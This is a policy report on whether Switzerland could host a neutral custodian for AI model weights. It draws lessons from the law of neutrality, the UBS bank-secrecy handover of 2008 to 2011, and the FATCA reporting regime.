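# Swiss neutrality under pressure: could a neutral state hold AI models for others?

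## What would a neutral custodian of AI models do, and what does Swiss neutrality promise?

Switzerland is permanently neutral, which means it does not take part in wars between other states. The major European powers recognised that status in 1815, and the country has since become a home for international organisations, talks between hostile governments and a great deal of foreign money. Some people now want it to host AI models too. Under their plans, a custodian in a neutral country would hold copies of the most capable models, so that states without such models could keep using them even if the country that built them wanted to cut off their access. A custodian here means a body that holds an asset for others and may release it only on agreed terms. The host state is the state where the custodian and the asset are located, and whose law and police have power over them.

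Whether Switzerland would make a good host can be judged partly from past cases. Foreign governments have pressed it about things it held for other people, chiefly bank accounts, and their demands and the results are on public record.

### What the custodian would hold

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, the weights are essentially a single computer file, and obtaining it is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. Unlike gold or a painting, the file can be stolen while the owner still has it, and making the thief return the copy would not undo the theft.

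Most users never hold a model's weights. They send requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company. The supplier can cut off access at any time, and so can a government with power over the supplier. Customers of the American developer Anthropic learned this in June 2026, when a US export order led the company to withdraw its two most advanced models from everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index on which all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States or China. The same two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time), so every other state is a customer. According to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo on a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held that same month, much of the foreign reaction to the June order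 concerned an American "kill switch" rather than the dangerous abilities that had prompted the order.

A worried customer state has alternatives to a custodian. It could accept the supplier's promises, but Woodward and Rogoyski think such promises are never fully believable. Their example is satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years and stopped in 2000, but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Its European allies then paid for their own system, Galileo. The state could also train its own models, but the cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a single run will probably cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

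A state could also download a model whose developer has published the weights. This is the best argument against using a custodian, since no other government can switch off a file on the state's own machines. The argument is weaker the further published models trail closed ones. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a 32-step attack to carry out on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, which ran with their safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Demand for a neutral deposit grows if the gap between open and closed models widens and shrinks to a few specialised uses if it closes, and the Stanford memo treats the question as unsettled.

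Access also matters for a treaty on dangerous AI. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and peace, argues that few states will back binding rules on extreme AI risks unless the deal also gives them access to the technology. A state that gives up building a technology wants assurance that it can use what others build.

### How a deposit is supposed to reassure

The developer, or its government, would give the custodian a copy of the weights. An agreement would list the states entitled to use the model and the events that trigger that right, such as a supplier cutting off service for reasons the agreement does not allow. If one of these events occurred, the custodian would act even if the supplier objected.

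This is an escrow, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could make its commitments on AI believable, defines as an arrangement in which an independent third party holds assets for two or more contracting parties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a rule that states must share access to leading models, which it says would be technically hard to implement without a trusted third party to act as escrow provider. Escrow replaces the supplier's promise with a third party's, which helps only if the third party is less likely to give in to pressure than the supplier is to change its mind.

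How a custodian gives an entitled state access to a model matters a good deal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a joint project among allied states that can give members a model in two ways. Users can query it remotely, or the project can transfer it to a licensed body in each member state, which then runs it there. If a custodian transferred a model, the host would permanently lose its power over that copy. With remote use, the entitled state would depend every day on the host's consent, chips and electricity supply. But a transfer is useless to a state without machines of its own. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), and its developer recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that having the weights is necessary but not sufficient, and a custodian that only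 stored the file would leave the poorest states about where they started.

The most developed proposal for a Swiss custodian is a personal essay, Gretzinger's *The Trust Layer*. It proposes a body that its member states own and govern, with its seat in Switzerland and its computers in the European Union. Developers would load their weights into secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that the machine's operator can check but cannot read. The essay bases its case for Switzerland on three institutions already there: the Bank for International Settlements, the physics laboratory CERN and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It concedes that US export law would still reach such a body and that the sanctions of 2022 reduced Switzerland's credibility. Because the computers would be in the EU, the weights would also be under the police of an EU country.

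### Disclosure demands and denial demands

A host can fail its depositors by giving in to either of two kinds of government demand. A disclosure demand is for the host to reveal or hand over what it holds for someone else. If the host complies, a rival gets the weights. A denial demand is for the host to keep the owner or beneficiary away from the asset. If the host complies, the entitled state cannot use the model, although nobody else has gained a copy. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow a similar pair from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied states at the centre of payment and internet networks. Such a state can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

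Disclosure is permanent because the weights can be copied. A host can reverse a denial of access, but a model that arrives two years late may be worth little. Protecting against one failure can also increase the risk of the other. A single sealed copy in a Swiss vault is fairly safe from disclosure, but one police order can make it inaccessible to everyone. Ten copies in ten countries would survive such an order but give a thief ten places to try. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the possibility that an escrow holder could destroy its contents if it noticed an attempt to seize them. Applied to model weights, this would stop a thief, but it would also achieve the aim of a government that only wanted to deny access.

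Swiss history offers a test of both disclosure and denial. The test of disclosure was bank secrecy. Article 47 of the Swiss Banking Act makes it a crime to reveal client data, but the United States wanted the names of American clients and eventually obtained them. The test of denial came in 2022, when Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia and froze Russian assets, blocking their use without changing their ownership.

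Neither case matches an AI deposit exactly. The government that demanded the bank clients' names was their own and was seeking unpaid tax, so it had a better claim than a rival state would have to somebody else's model. The frozen assets belonged to people and organisations that the EU had linked to a war of aggression, whereas a state cut off from an AI model may have done nothing similar. Switzerland might therefore resist harder over model weights than it did over bank accounts, but a great power would probably also push harder.

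### What the law of neutrality requires

The Swiss Diet, the old assembly of the cantons, first officially declared neutrality in 1674, after France had invaded neighbouring Franche-Comté, and did so again in 1813, as French rule over Switzerland collapsed. Because a neutral Switzerland suited them, the major powers recognised its neutrality at the Congress of Vienna in 1815. At the Paris peace conference that followed, they recognised it as permanent under international law, calling it "in the interest of European politics as a whole". The Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, stresses in its report *Clarity and guidance on neutrality policy* (2022) that although other states recognise Swiss neutrality, Switzerland may decide for itself to give it up.

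The binding part is the law of neutrality, the duties of a neutral state in a war between other states. Most of the written law is in two Hague Conventions of 1907, both of which Switzerland ratified in 1910. The *Convention Concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907) has little to do with a landlocked host. *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907) covers land war. Belligerents may not move troops, or convoys of munitions or supplies, across neutral territory, and they may not recruit or set up military communications stations there. The neutral state must not allow any of this. It need not stop private firms from exporting arms to either side, but under Article 9 any restriction it does impose must apply impartially to both. In *Neutrality* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) adds a ban on supplying war-related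 goods from state-owned stocks. In return, the neutral state's territory is inviolable.

Nothing in the Convention's 25 articles obliges a neutral state to keep foreigners' assets safe and available, or to protect them from sanctions or the orders of foreign courts. The inviolability of neutral territory restricts belligerents and gives a foreign depositor no claim against the neutral state. Article 19, the only clause on belligerent property in neutral hands, instead allows a neutral state to keep and use railway material that has come from a belligerent's territory "in case of necessity", provided that it pays compensation. The drafters had locomotives in mind in 1907, so the article shouldn't be read as a right to seize AI models.

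Article 9 comes closest to helping a beneficiary. If weights counted as something "which can be of use to an army or a fleet", Switzerland could not forbid private exports of them to one belligerent and allow them to the other. The rule affected policy in the Kosovo war of 1999, when the Federal Council declined to join the EU's oil embargo on Yugoslavia, partly because it would have had to apply the same embargo to NATO members at war. But the protection is weak, because a host can comply by refusing both sides. After Russia took Crimea in 2014, Switzerland banned imports of firearms from Russia and therefore had to ban them from Ukraine too.

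The duties could even conflict with releasing a model. If the custodian were a Swiss state body and an entitled state that was at war asked for its copy of a model with military uses, handing it over might closely resemble supplying war-related goods from state stocks. Nobody has settled whether weights are such goods, so a careful depositor would want an answer before signing. The Federal Council admits that the old rules leave wide room for interpretation, and gives cyber operations as an example.

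The law of neutrality also applies only in wars between states. It does not cover civil wars, and it gives way to measures ordered by the UN Security Council. Most pressure on a host comes outside any war in which the host could be neutral. For example, the law did not apply when American prosecutors pursued Swiss banks, because the cases were unrelated to any war between the United States and another state.

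### What neutrality policy adds

Beyond its legal duties, Switzerland has a neutrality policy, meaning what it chooses to do so that others believe in its neutrality. This policy covers both freezing accounts and the treatment of international organisations on Swiss soil, so the government can vary its approach to both halves of the custodian question. The Federal Council described the economic sanctions on Russia as "neither required nor prohibited under the law of neutrality". After the sanctions decision, the foreign ministry's *Questions and answers on Switzerland's neutrality* (FDFA, 2022) explained that no treaty defines neutrality policy and that Switzerland exercises its own discretion case by case.

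Switzerland has used that discretion both to join sanctions and to stay out of them. It joined some of the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy in 1935, then returned in 1938 to a strict neutrality without sanctions. In 1951, while still officially following strict neutrality, it secretly agreed to take part in the Western embargo on technology for the Communist bloc, under pressure mainly from the United States. This is the most worrying precedent for anyone planning to deposit AI models, because the United States used export controls on technology in June 2026. In 1990 Switzerland adopted UN sanctions against Iraq although it was not a UN member, and a government White Paper of 1993 then accepted non-UN sanctions as well, subject to a decision in each case. The White Paper's policy still applies, and in September 2026 70.15 per cent of voters rejected an initiative that would have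 barred most non-UN sanctions on states at war.

The Swiss government has discretion over its neutrality policy, but it has reasons to hesitate before handing over deposits. The policy is meant to persuade other states that Switzerland will stay neutral in the next war, and a reputation for doing so would make them doubt it. Neutrality is also popular. In a survey by the university ETH Zurich a few months after the invasion of Ukraine, 89 per cent of Swiss people still wanted to keep it. However, these reasons give a foreign state no claim it could take to court.

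A custodian would therefore need more than the host's neutrality: a treaty in which Switzerland made specific promises about the weights, and a policy that favoured keeping them. There is some evidence that Switzerland takes specific commitments seriously. When the EU tightened its sanctions on Iran, Switzerland decided in 2011 not to adopt the measures against the Iranian central bank or the oil embargo. A key factor was its formal role as the protecting power that represents interests between the United States and Iran, which have no diplomatic relations.

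## How did the United States obtain the names of UBS's clients?

Swiss criminal law protected the names of Swiss banks' American clients, so their privacy did not depend on Swiss neutrality policy. A treaty with the United States fixed the cases in which Switzerland would reveal those names. UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, nonetheless handed over several hundred client files in February 2009, and the Swiss tax office then processed about 4,450 more accounts on behalf of the United States. Swiss judges ruled against the authorities twice during this process.

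### What bank secrecy covered in 2008

Swiss bankers had treated discretion as good practice for centuries, and according to the financial comparison site moneyland.ch, breaking it was already a civil offence before 1934. That year, Parliament put bank secrecy into Article 47 of the Banking Act (*Swiss Federal Act on Banks and Savings Banks*, 1934), which was aimed at bankers who leaked data. Until July 2015, no provision specifically covered outsiders who received leaked data, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Criminal Liability in Switzerland for Resale of Stolen Banking Data* (2015).

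Swiss bank secrecy always had exceptions. A foreign government could request a client's data under a treaty. If the request met the treaty's conditions, the Swiss authorities could order the bank to supply the file and then send it to that government. The client could appeal to a court before the file was sent.

The treaty for American tax cases was the double taxation agreement of 2 October 1996, under which the two countries exchanged information to prevent "tax fraud or the like". Swiss law distinguishes tax fraud from tax evasion. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of G.S.B. v. Switzerland* (2015), a judgment on a complaint by one of the UBS clients, describes evasion as the mere failure to declare an account to the tax authorities. Fraud requires something more active, such as forged documents or "creative accountancy". An American who left a Zurich account off his tax return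 had evaded tax, and Switzerland would not help the United States find him unless he had also forged papers to hide the money.

Most of the hidden accounts that the United States later pursued were simply undeclared, which Swiss law treated as tax evasion rather than tax fraud. American law makes no such distinction, so American officials saw Switzerland as sheltering criminals. The Swiss could answer that they were applying a treaty the United States had signed.

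### Birkenfeld and the clients without names

In 2000 UBS agreed to report to the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the income of American clients who held US securities in UBS accounts. According to the US Department of Justice press release *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, UBS staff then helped clients avoid the reporting by opening new accounts in the names of nominees and sham companies and moving the clients' assets into them, so that no American appeared as the beneficiary. Prosecutors alleged that Swiss bankers travelled to the United States about 3,800 times in 2004 to discuss clients' Swiss accounts, and that some carried encrypted laptops to avoid detection.

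Much of this came out through Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS private banker who had looked after North American clients in Geneva. In September 2007 the Justice Department told UBS that a former client adviser had informed on it, and soon afterwards began demanding client data. Birkenfeld was himself indicted in April 2008, according to a statement by Senator Carl Levin published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and pleaded guilty to conspiracy that June. In July the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held a hearing on UBS and the Liechtenstein bank LGT after a six-month inquiry. At the hearing, UBS promised to close the offending accounts.

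American officials now knew that thousands of undeclared accounts existed, but not who owned them. An ordinary summons names the taxpayer, so the IRS used a "John Doe" summons, which lets it demand records that would identify taxpayers it can describe but cannot name. "John Doe" is the American placeholder for an unknown person. A federal court in Miami authorised the IRS to serve the summons on UBS in June 2008, and the IRS issued it on 21 July, but UBS could not comply without breaking Swiss law.

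The IRS also used the route that Swiss law provided. On 16 July 2008 it asked the Swiss tax office for help under the 1996 treaty, again without naming any clients. The tax office ordered UBS to supply the files that matched the request and received 285. In mid-October it began issuing decisions to pass them on, and some of the clients appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, which hears complaints against federal authorities.

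### The handover of February 2009

While the appeals were still pending, US officials pressed to get the client data sooner. The fullest dated account is in *2C_127/2010* (2011), the judgment of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht) that ended the litigation over the handover. On 8 December 2008 US prosecutors told UBS that they would move to indict it unless client data arrived quickly. A week later, officials from the US Justice and Treasury departments told the Swiss government that the treaty procedure was too slow and that they expected a significant amount of data around the end of the year.

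UBS was poorly placed to face a criminal charge. In October the government and the Swiss National Bank had to intervene because a shortage of liquid funds threatened UBS's existence, according to *Die Behörden unter dem Druck der Finanzkrise und der Herausgabe von UBS-Kundendaten* (2010), a report by parliament's oversight committees, the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen. On 19 December the Federal Council asked the banking regulator to take every measure needed to stop the United States from acting on its own against UBS. The Federal Council did not use its own emergency powers, which later became important in court.

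A new regulator, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), took over at the start of 2009. On 17 February the Justice Department threatened to charge UBS immediately unless it got the data. The next day FINMA ordered UBS to hand over 285 files on 255 clients. FINMA reasoned that UBS faced contradictory legal duties in the two countries and could not avert the charge by itself, and that a charge would endanger the bank and the Swiss financial system. It relied on Articles 25 and 26 of the Banking Act, which allow it to take protective measures when a bank is at risk of insolvency. FINMA enforced the order at once, and the American embassy received the files that evening.

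UBS settled with the Justice Department the same day through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but suspend it while the defendant meets agreed conditions. UBS admitted helping American clients cheat the tax authorities, promised to give up its cross-border business with such clients, and agreed to pay 780 million dollars. Of this, 380 million was surrendered profit and the rest was for lost tax, according to Crook's *Swiss Bank settles U.S. tax charges*. The department would suspend the prosecution for at least 18 months and drop it if UBS met the conditions.

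Eight of the people and companies affected learned of the order from the media. They were already contesting the treaty request, and on 20 February they faxed an appeal to the Federal Administrative Court. At 19:34 that evening the court banned FINMA and UBS from giving their documents to anyone, the American authorities in particular. The documents had gone to the Americans two days earlier, and on 26 February the court declared the ban moot. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Zwischenentscheid vom 30. April 2009* (2009), the court's interim decision in the case, lists account statements, company documents, emails, correspondence and the client advisers' notes among the files handed over.

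FINMA argued that clients had no right to appeal against protective measures for a bank, and that they no longer had an interest worth protecting because the data had already been handed over. It also conceded that UBS had held enough liquid funds on the day of the order, and that the danger came from the American threat. A court ban on releasing AI model weights would also be useless if it came after a copy had been handed over.

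### The suit for 52,000 accounts

On 19 February 2009, the day after UBS signed the deferred prosecution agreement, the IRS asked the court in Miami to enforce the John Doe summons and make UBS name the holders of 52,000 accounts. UBS had accepted in the agreement that the IRS would bring this suit, and that disobeying a resulting court order could count as a breach. If UBS lost in Miami and then obeyed Swiss law by withholding the names, the United States could revive the criminal charge.

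The Swiss government resisted this demand far more firmly than the first. On 30 April it told the Miami court that Switzerland's legal system and sovereignty must be respected, according to the chronology in the State Secretariat for Migration's *Agreement between the United States of America and Switzerland*. On 1 July the Federal Council authorised the justice ministry to forbid UBS to supply the data. If necessary, the ministry could seize the documents or restrict access to the bank's computer systems, so that UBS could not obey an American order. A week later the government told the court that it had prepared these measures.

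Switzerland's readiness to use its police powers to keep the data in the country is the part of the UBS story that would most encourage a depositor. A host would need the same powers to protect AI weights from a custodian that was about to give in. But the threatened seizure was never tested. Talks between the two governments had begun in mid-June, and on 12 July the US government and UBS asked the court to suspend the case. The public record does not show how much the threat contributed to the smaller American demand that followed. By then, the IRS was also getting names from account holders who came forward on their own.

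### The agreement of August 2009

After six rounds of negotiation, the two governments signed an agreement on 19 August 2009. The United States agreed to drop its suit and submit a new request under the 1996 treaty, and Switzerland agreed to process that request within a year. The request would cover about 4,450 accounts, less than a tenth of the 52,000.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreement between the United States of America and the Swiss Confederation* required the Swiss tax office to set up a special task force, decide the first 500 cases within 90 days and finish the rest within 360. The United States would withdraw the summons for accounts outside the request by the end of 2009. For accounts in the request, it would withdraw the summons once it had information on 10,000 undisclosed UBS accounts from any source, or at the latest 370 days after signing. If the results fell well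 short of what could reasonably be expected, either side could take "proportionate rebalancing measures".

An annex listed the criteria for choosing the accounts. The Financial Transparency Coalition's copy, *Annex to the Swiss-US Agreement in UBS Case* (2009), begins with the rule that a request for information normally has to identify the person concerned, then justifies an exception by the specific wrongdoing in the UBS case. The two governments kept the annex secret for 90 days, and an account holder who learned why his file met the criteria faced criminal penalties if he told anyone else. The Swiss government acknowledged that the United States wanted the secrecy to help its voluntary disclosure programme, under which Americans could report their own hidden accounts. Clients who did not know whether they were on the list had a reason to come forward, because the IRS would not accept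 anyone into the programme whose name it had already obtained through the treaty request.

The Swiss government now had to reconcile the agreement with the 1996 treaty, which did not obviously cover most of the 4,450 accounts. *Agreement between Switzerland and the USA concerning UBS* (2009), the government's press kit, explains how it did so. The treaty's protocol defined fraudulent conduct more broadly than Swiss criminal law did, and included conduct that a country's own tax office could investigate by coercive means. Swiss law allowed such investigations for serious tax offences, including continued evasion of large sums, so the government concluded that "tax fraud or the like" already covered these cases. Because the agreement only applied an existing treaty, the Federal Council could sign it without asking parliament. According to the press kit, clients also kept their right of appeal.

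### Two rulings against the authorities

On 5 January 2010 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA's order to hand over the data the previous February had been unlawful. The court accepted that the government had good reason to believe it faced an emergency. But it held that Articles 25 and 26 did not permit FINMA to reveal client data, which could leave the country only through the procedures for assisting foreign states. If there was an emergency, the Federal Council should have acted itself, because FINMA could not use the government's emergency powers.

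Some Swiss lawyers welcomed the ruling as proof that bank secrecy still had force. The law professor Peter V. Kunz told Kisseloff (2010) that it showed foreigners the state could not simply lift bank secrecy. FINMA (2010) repeated that disclosure had been the only way to avoid proceedings that threatened UBS's existence, and complained that the court had neither considered nor disputed this. It later appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which it said could now settle how much legal latitude the regulator had in a crisis.

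On 21 January the Federal Administrative Court decided a test case on the August agreement, which did more damage to the government's plans. The court's press release, *Legal Assistance Proceedings in the Case of UBS* (2010), explains the reasoning. The agreement was only a memorandum of understanding, so it could not change the 1996 treaty. Under that treaty, "tax fraud or the like" required more than inactivity. An American who failed to file Form W-9, which identifies an American account holder to the bank for tax purposes, had not committed fraud, however large the sums. The account holder won, and the government could not appeal.

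The government estimated that the ruling blocked about 4,200 of the 4,450 cases. In the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council Aims to Execute UBS Agreement with USA* (2010), the government accepted the judgment, had the tax office cancel 25 other decisions that were under appeal, and warned that the United States might revive its suit. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the government feared that an American judge would then order UBS to release the data and enforce the order with very large fines.

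### Parliament changes the law

The agreement's weakness was that it ranked below the 1996 treaty. The court had mentioned that parliament could fix this by approving it as a treaty of equal rank. On 31 March 2010 the two governments signed an amending protocol that took provisional effect the same day. The Swiss tax office could then keep preparing files while it waited for parliament, but it could not send the blocked ones to the United States.

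Parliament approved the agreement and the protocol on 17 June 2010 but ruled out an optional referendum, a popular vote that takes place if enough citizens demand one. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the Federal Administrative Court had considered in its January judgment that an agreement with such obligations should go to parliament and also be open to an optional referendum. The government argued that no referendum was required because the agreement contained no "important legislative provisions".

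On 15 July 2010 the same court decided a new test case, and the client lost, although her account fell into category 2/A/b of the annex, the same category on which the January client had won. According to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Swiss Court Upholds Release of UBS Client Data to U.S. Tax* (2010), Article 190 of the Swiss constitution obliges courts to apply international law, and the agreement was now a treaty, so judges had to apply it even if it violated the constitution or federal statutes. It also prevailed over the 1996 treaty and the European Convention on Human Rights, because it was newer and international law has no general ranking among treaties. The only exceptions are a few peremptory norms (*jus cogens*) that no treaty may override, and bank secrecy is not one of them.

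Clients also objected that the new treaty covered accounts from 2001 to 2008, when Switzerland had refused help in evasion cases. The court answered that rules on assisting foreign states are procedural and that a state may apply new procedural rules to past events.

The courts had ruled against the government in January, and it had obeyed. Parliament then changed the law that the judges had applied, and the government got its result within six months. Defenders of the Swiss system can fairly say that an elected parliament should decide such matters, and that the court had told the government how to proceed. But this was little comfort to clients who had opened accounts under the old rules. Parliament could change the rules in the same way for a custodian of AI models if its only protection were ordinary Swiss law.

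The Swiss tax office finished examining the 4,450 files by the deadline, and on 15 November 2010 the IRS withdrew the John Doe summons for good.

### The Federal Supreme Court upholds FINMA

The legality of the February handover was still unsettled when the Federal Supreme Court heard FINMA's appeal, more than two years after the United States had received the files. The court took the case because the same question could arise in another crisis. It added that judges could hardly ever review such orders in time, since they take effect immediately.

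On 15 July 2011 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court ruled that FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had acted lawfully in giving UBS client data to the US Department of Justice. According to its press release, *Übergabe von Kundendaten der UBS durch die Finanzmarktaufsicht (FINMA) an das US-Justizdepartement* (Bundesgericht, 2011), the court agreed with the lower court that Articles 25 and 26 of the Banking Act allow a regulator to intervene in a bank's management but not to suspend bank secrecy at the clients' expense. It instead based its ruling on the "general police powers clause", which lets authorities act without a specific law to avert a serious and imminent danger to fundamental interests. The lower court had faulted the Federal Council for leaving the decision to FINMA, but the Federal Supreme Court held that FINMA could rely on the clause because it had acted with the Council's consent.

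Whether UBS was close to collapse remains open. In *UBS client data* (2011), its statement on the ruling, FINMA said that charges would have seriously jeopardised the bank's liquidity and so its existence. The clients, however, told the court that the parliamentary oversight report showed that the matter had not been urgent, that UBS itself had not expected an indictment, and that UBS had asked the Justice Department for the threatening letter. They also objected that FINMA's chairman, Eugen Haltiner, had worked at UBS for 32 years. The Federal Supreme Court held only that FINMA had good reason to expect a charge and could reasonably assume that it would bankrupt the bank. This sets a fairly low bar for a future emergency, because the authorities need only a well-founded fear of disaster.

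### What the clients lost and what UBS kept

UBS handed over the data of 255 clients in February without a hearing for them. By November 2009 the U.S. Department of Justice had successfully prosecuted six UBS customers whose data the bank had supplied under the settlement. A court ruled in the clients' favour in January 2010, but the ruling could not undo the handover, and the Federal Supreme Court later overturned it.

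Clients in the larger group were treated better, because they had notice and could appeal before their data left the country. The man behind the Strasbourg case, a Saudi and American citizen living in Miami, won an appeal in September 2010, when the Federal Administrative Court set aside the decision on his file because the tax office had not heard him properly. The tax office then heard him and reached the same decision in November. He appealed again and lost, and his data went to the IRS in December 2012, two years after the IRS had withdrawn the summons. These clients could no longer win by arguing that they had only evaded tax, which would previously have protected them.

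In May 2011, before his data left Switzerland, the Miami client had complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the transfer violated his right to privacy. In 2015 the judges unanimously rejected the complaint. They reasoned that bank data is purely financial and deserves less protection than intimate personal details, and that Switzerland had a legitimate interest in protecting its economy and avoiding a major conflict with the United States. They also gave weight to the appeals he had been allowed to bring. They didn't decide whether the agreement should have been subject to a referendum, since they thought the agreement would have been a legal basis for the transfer either way.

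UBS paid 780 million dollars and gave up its cross-border business with American clients. According to the International Business Times, the investigation had also led customers to withdraw billions of francs. But UBS avoided an immediate trial, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it complied. The news report *Tax truce* noted that the August agreement imposed no further fine. The agreement also removed the threat of an American order for information on 52,000 accounts. The two governments wrote that any measures to correct a shortfall could not impose new obligations on the bank. Article 7 gave no rights or benefits to third parties other than UBS, so the bank had a standing in the agreement that its clients lacked.

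## How did FATCA make disclosure routine?

The United States needed an informer, a court summons and a treaty to get the names of UBS's clients, and the result covered only one bank. On 18 March 2010, while a Swiss court ruling still blocked the release of most of the UBS files, the United States enacted the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). The law requires banks worldwide to identify their American clients and report them to the IRS every year. A bank that does not comply loses 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States. Switzerland signed agreements on applying the law in 2013 and 2024. Meanwhile, American prosecutors kept pursuing Swiss banks for past conduct.

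### Registration, reporting and the 30 per cent tax

FATCA covers foreign financial institutions, including banks, investment funds and some insurers. According to the IRS's *FATCA information for foreign financial institutions and entities*, an institution must register and agree to report or face a 30 per cent withholding tax on certain payments from US sources, such as dividends and interest. Some small local banks and retirement funds are exempt. Each registered institution receives an identification number, and the IRS publishes a list that payers can check before they send money.

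Payers do most of the enforcing. The IRS's *FATCA information for U.S. financial institutions and entities* explains that American payers must withhold the 30 per cent if they cannot document the foreign recipient. Foreign banks have a similar duty. The Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Abkommen zwischen der Schweiz und den Vereinigten Staaten von Amerika* (2025), a report on the newer of the two agreements, notes that a Swiss bank passing on American payments must deduct 30 per cent if the recipient is a non-participating institution. A bank outside the system therefore can't escape the tax by collecting its dividends through a registered bank.

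A registered bank has to search its accounts for American clients. For accounts that individuals already held on 30 June 2014, the Swiss rules exempt balances of up to 50,000 dollars. For balances between 50,000 and one million dollars, the bank searches its electronic records for signs such as a US birthplace or address. Larger accounts need a closer check, which can include searching paper files and asking the client's adviser. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so the bank may also have to report someone who was born there, left as a baby and has lived in Switzerland ever since.

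### What refusal would cost

A hypothetical Swiss bank holds two billion dollars of American securities for its clients, with 1.2 billion in shares and 800 million in bonds. The shares pay two per cent a year in dividends, or 24 million dollars, and the bonds pay four per cent in interest, or 32 million. The clients are Swiss residents, who would ordinarily pay 15 per cent US tax on the dividends under the tax treaty and nothing on the interest. If the bank registers under FATCA, its clients pay 3.6 million dollars in US tax.

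If the bank refuses, payers withhold 30 per cent of the whole 56 million dollars, which is 16.8 million. The clients lose an extra 13.2 million a year. Suppose the bank also has 200 American clients with a million dollars each and earns two million dollars from them by charging a one per cent fee. Protecting the Americans then costs its other clients more than six times that amount.

Those other clients would soon leave. If they moved their American securities to a registered bank, the refusing bank would lose another 20 million dollars a year in fees. Clients could perhaps reclaim some of the withheld tax, but they would have to file with the IRS, which people who chose a bank for its discretion would probably not want to do.

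Closing its American accounts would not spare a bank the tax either, because the tax depends on the bank's status, not on whether it has American clients. The bank could avoid the tax by selling every American security it holds for itself and its clients, but a wealth manager without American shares or government bonds would have little to offer. Refusing to comply with FATCA was therefore legally possible but commercially almost impossible, and the United States did not need to bring criminal charges to achieve this.

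### Model 2: banks report directly to the IRS

Under FATCA alone, a Swiss bank would still have faced conflicting laws, because reporting a client without consent would break Swiss secrecy law. The United States offered other governments two kinds of agreement to resolve such conflicts. In Model 1, banks report to their own tax office, which passes the data to the IRS. In Model 2, they report to the IRS directly.

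Switzerland signed a Model 2 agreement on 14 February 2013. The government's explanatory report, *Erläuternder Bericht zum Abkommen zwischen der Schweiz und den USA*, describes Model 2 as meant mainly for states that reject automatic exchange of information. Switzerland was then such a state, and the choice let it say that its tax office was not automatically sending client files abroad. In return, as FM magazine's *US and Switzerland sign tax compliance agreement* reported, the United States had to exempt from the withholding Swiss institutions that registered and complied. Both houses of parliament approved the agreement, and it took effect in June 2014.

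Under Model 2, banks ask American clients for consent to send their account details to the IRS. If a client refuses, the bank reports the account only as part of a total, without a name. The United States can then ask the Swiss tax office for the details through a group request, which describes a class of clients without naming them, much as the UBS request did.

For several years, refusing consent worked rather well. According to *FATCA agreement* (2026), a page by the State Secretariat for International Finance (SIF), the United States could make such group requests only from 20 September 2019, when an amendment to the tax treaty came into force. The two governments had signed the amendment ten years earlier, but the US Senate had held it up. Once it was in force, the requests could reach back to 30 June 2014. A client who refused consent gained about five years and the chance to contest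 the transfer in a Swiss court, but had little prospect of keeping the account hidden for good.

### Model 1: the two governments exchange data

The Federal Council decided in October 2014 to negotiate a switch to Model 1, four months after Model 2 took effect. It had just accepted automatic exchange with other countries, so the main reason for preferring Model 2 no longer applied. The talks took almost ten years, and the two governments signed the new agreement in Bern on 27 June 2024.

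Swiss banks will send their data to the Federal Tax Administration, which will forward it to the IRS within nine months of the end of each year. The tax office will report every account that a bank identifies as American, so clients will no longer be able to refuse consent, and group requests will end. The Department of Finance presents this as a simplification, and it is one for the banks, which will no longer have to sort clients by consent or report some accounts twice.

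Account data currently flows only from Switzerland to the United States, according to the Swiss Federal Council's press release *Bundesrat eröffnet Vernehmlassung für den Wechsel des FATCA-Modells* (2025). Under the new model, Switzerland would also receive data about its own taxpayers, but the exchange would be far from equal.

| Data on each account | Switzerland sends | The United States sends |
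|---|---|---|
| Name, address and tax number of the holder | Yes | Yes |
| Account number and name of the bank | Yes | Yes |
| Balance at the end of the year | Yes | No |
| Interest on deposits | Yes | Yes |
| Dividends | All | Only from US sources |
| Proceeds from selling securities | Yes | No |
| People who control a company or other entity that holds the account | Yes, if American | No |

The last row matters most to anyone who wants to hide money. A Zurich bank must report an American who controls a Panamanian company with an account there, but the IRS does not report a Zurich resident who holds a New York bank account through a company. The missing balances are also a serious gap, because Swiss cantons tax wealth as well as income.

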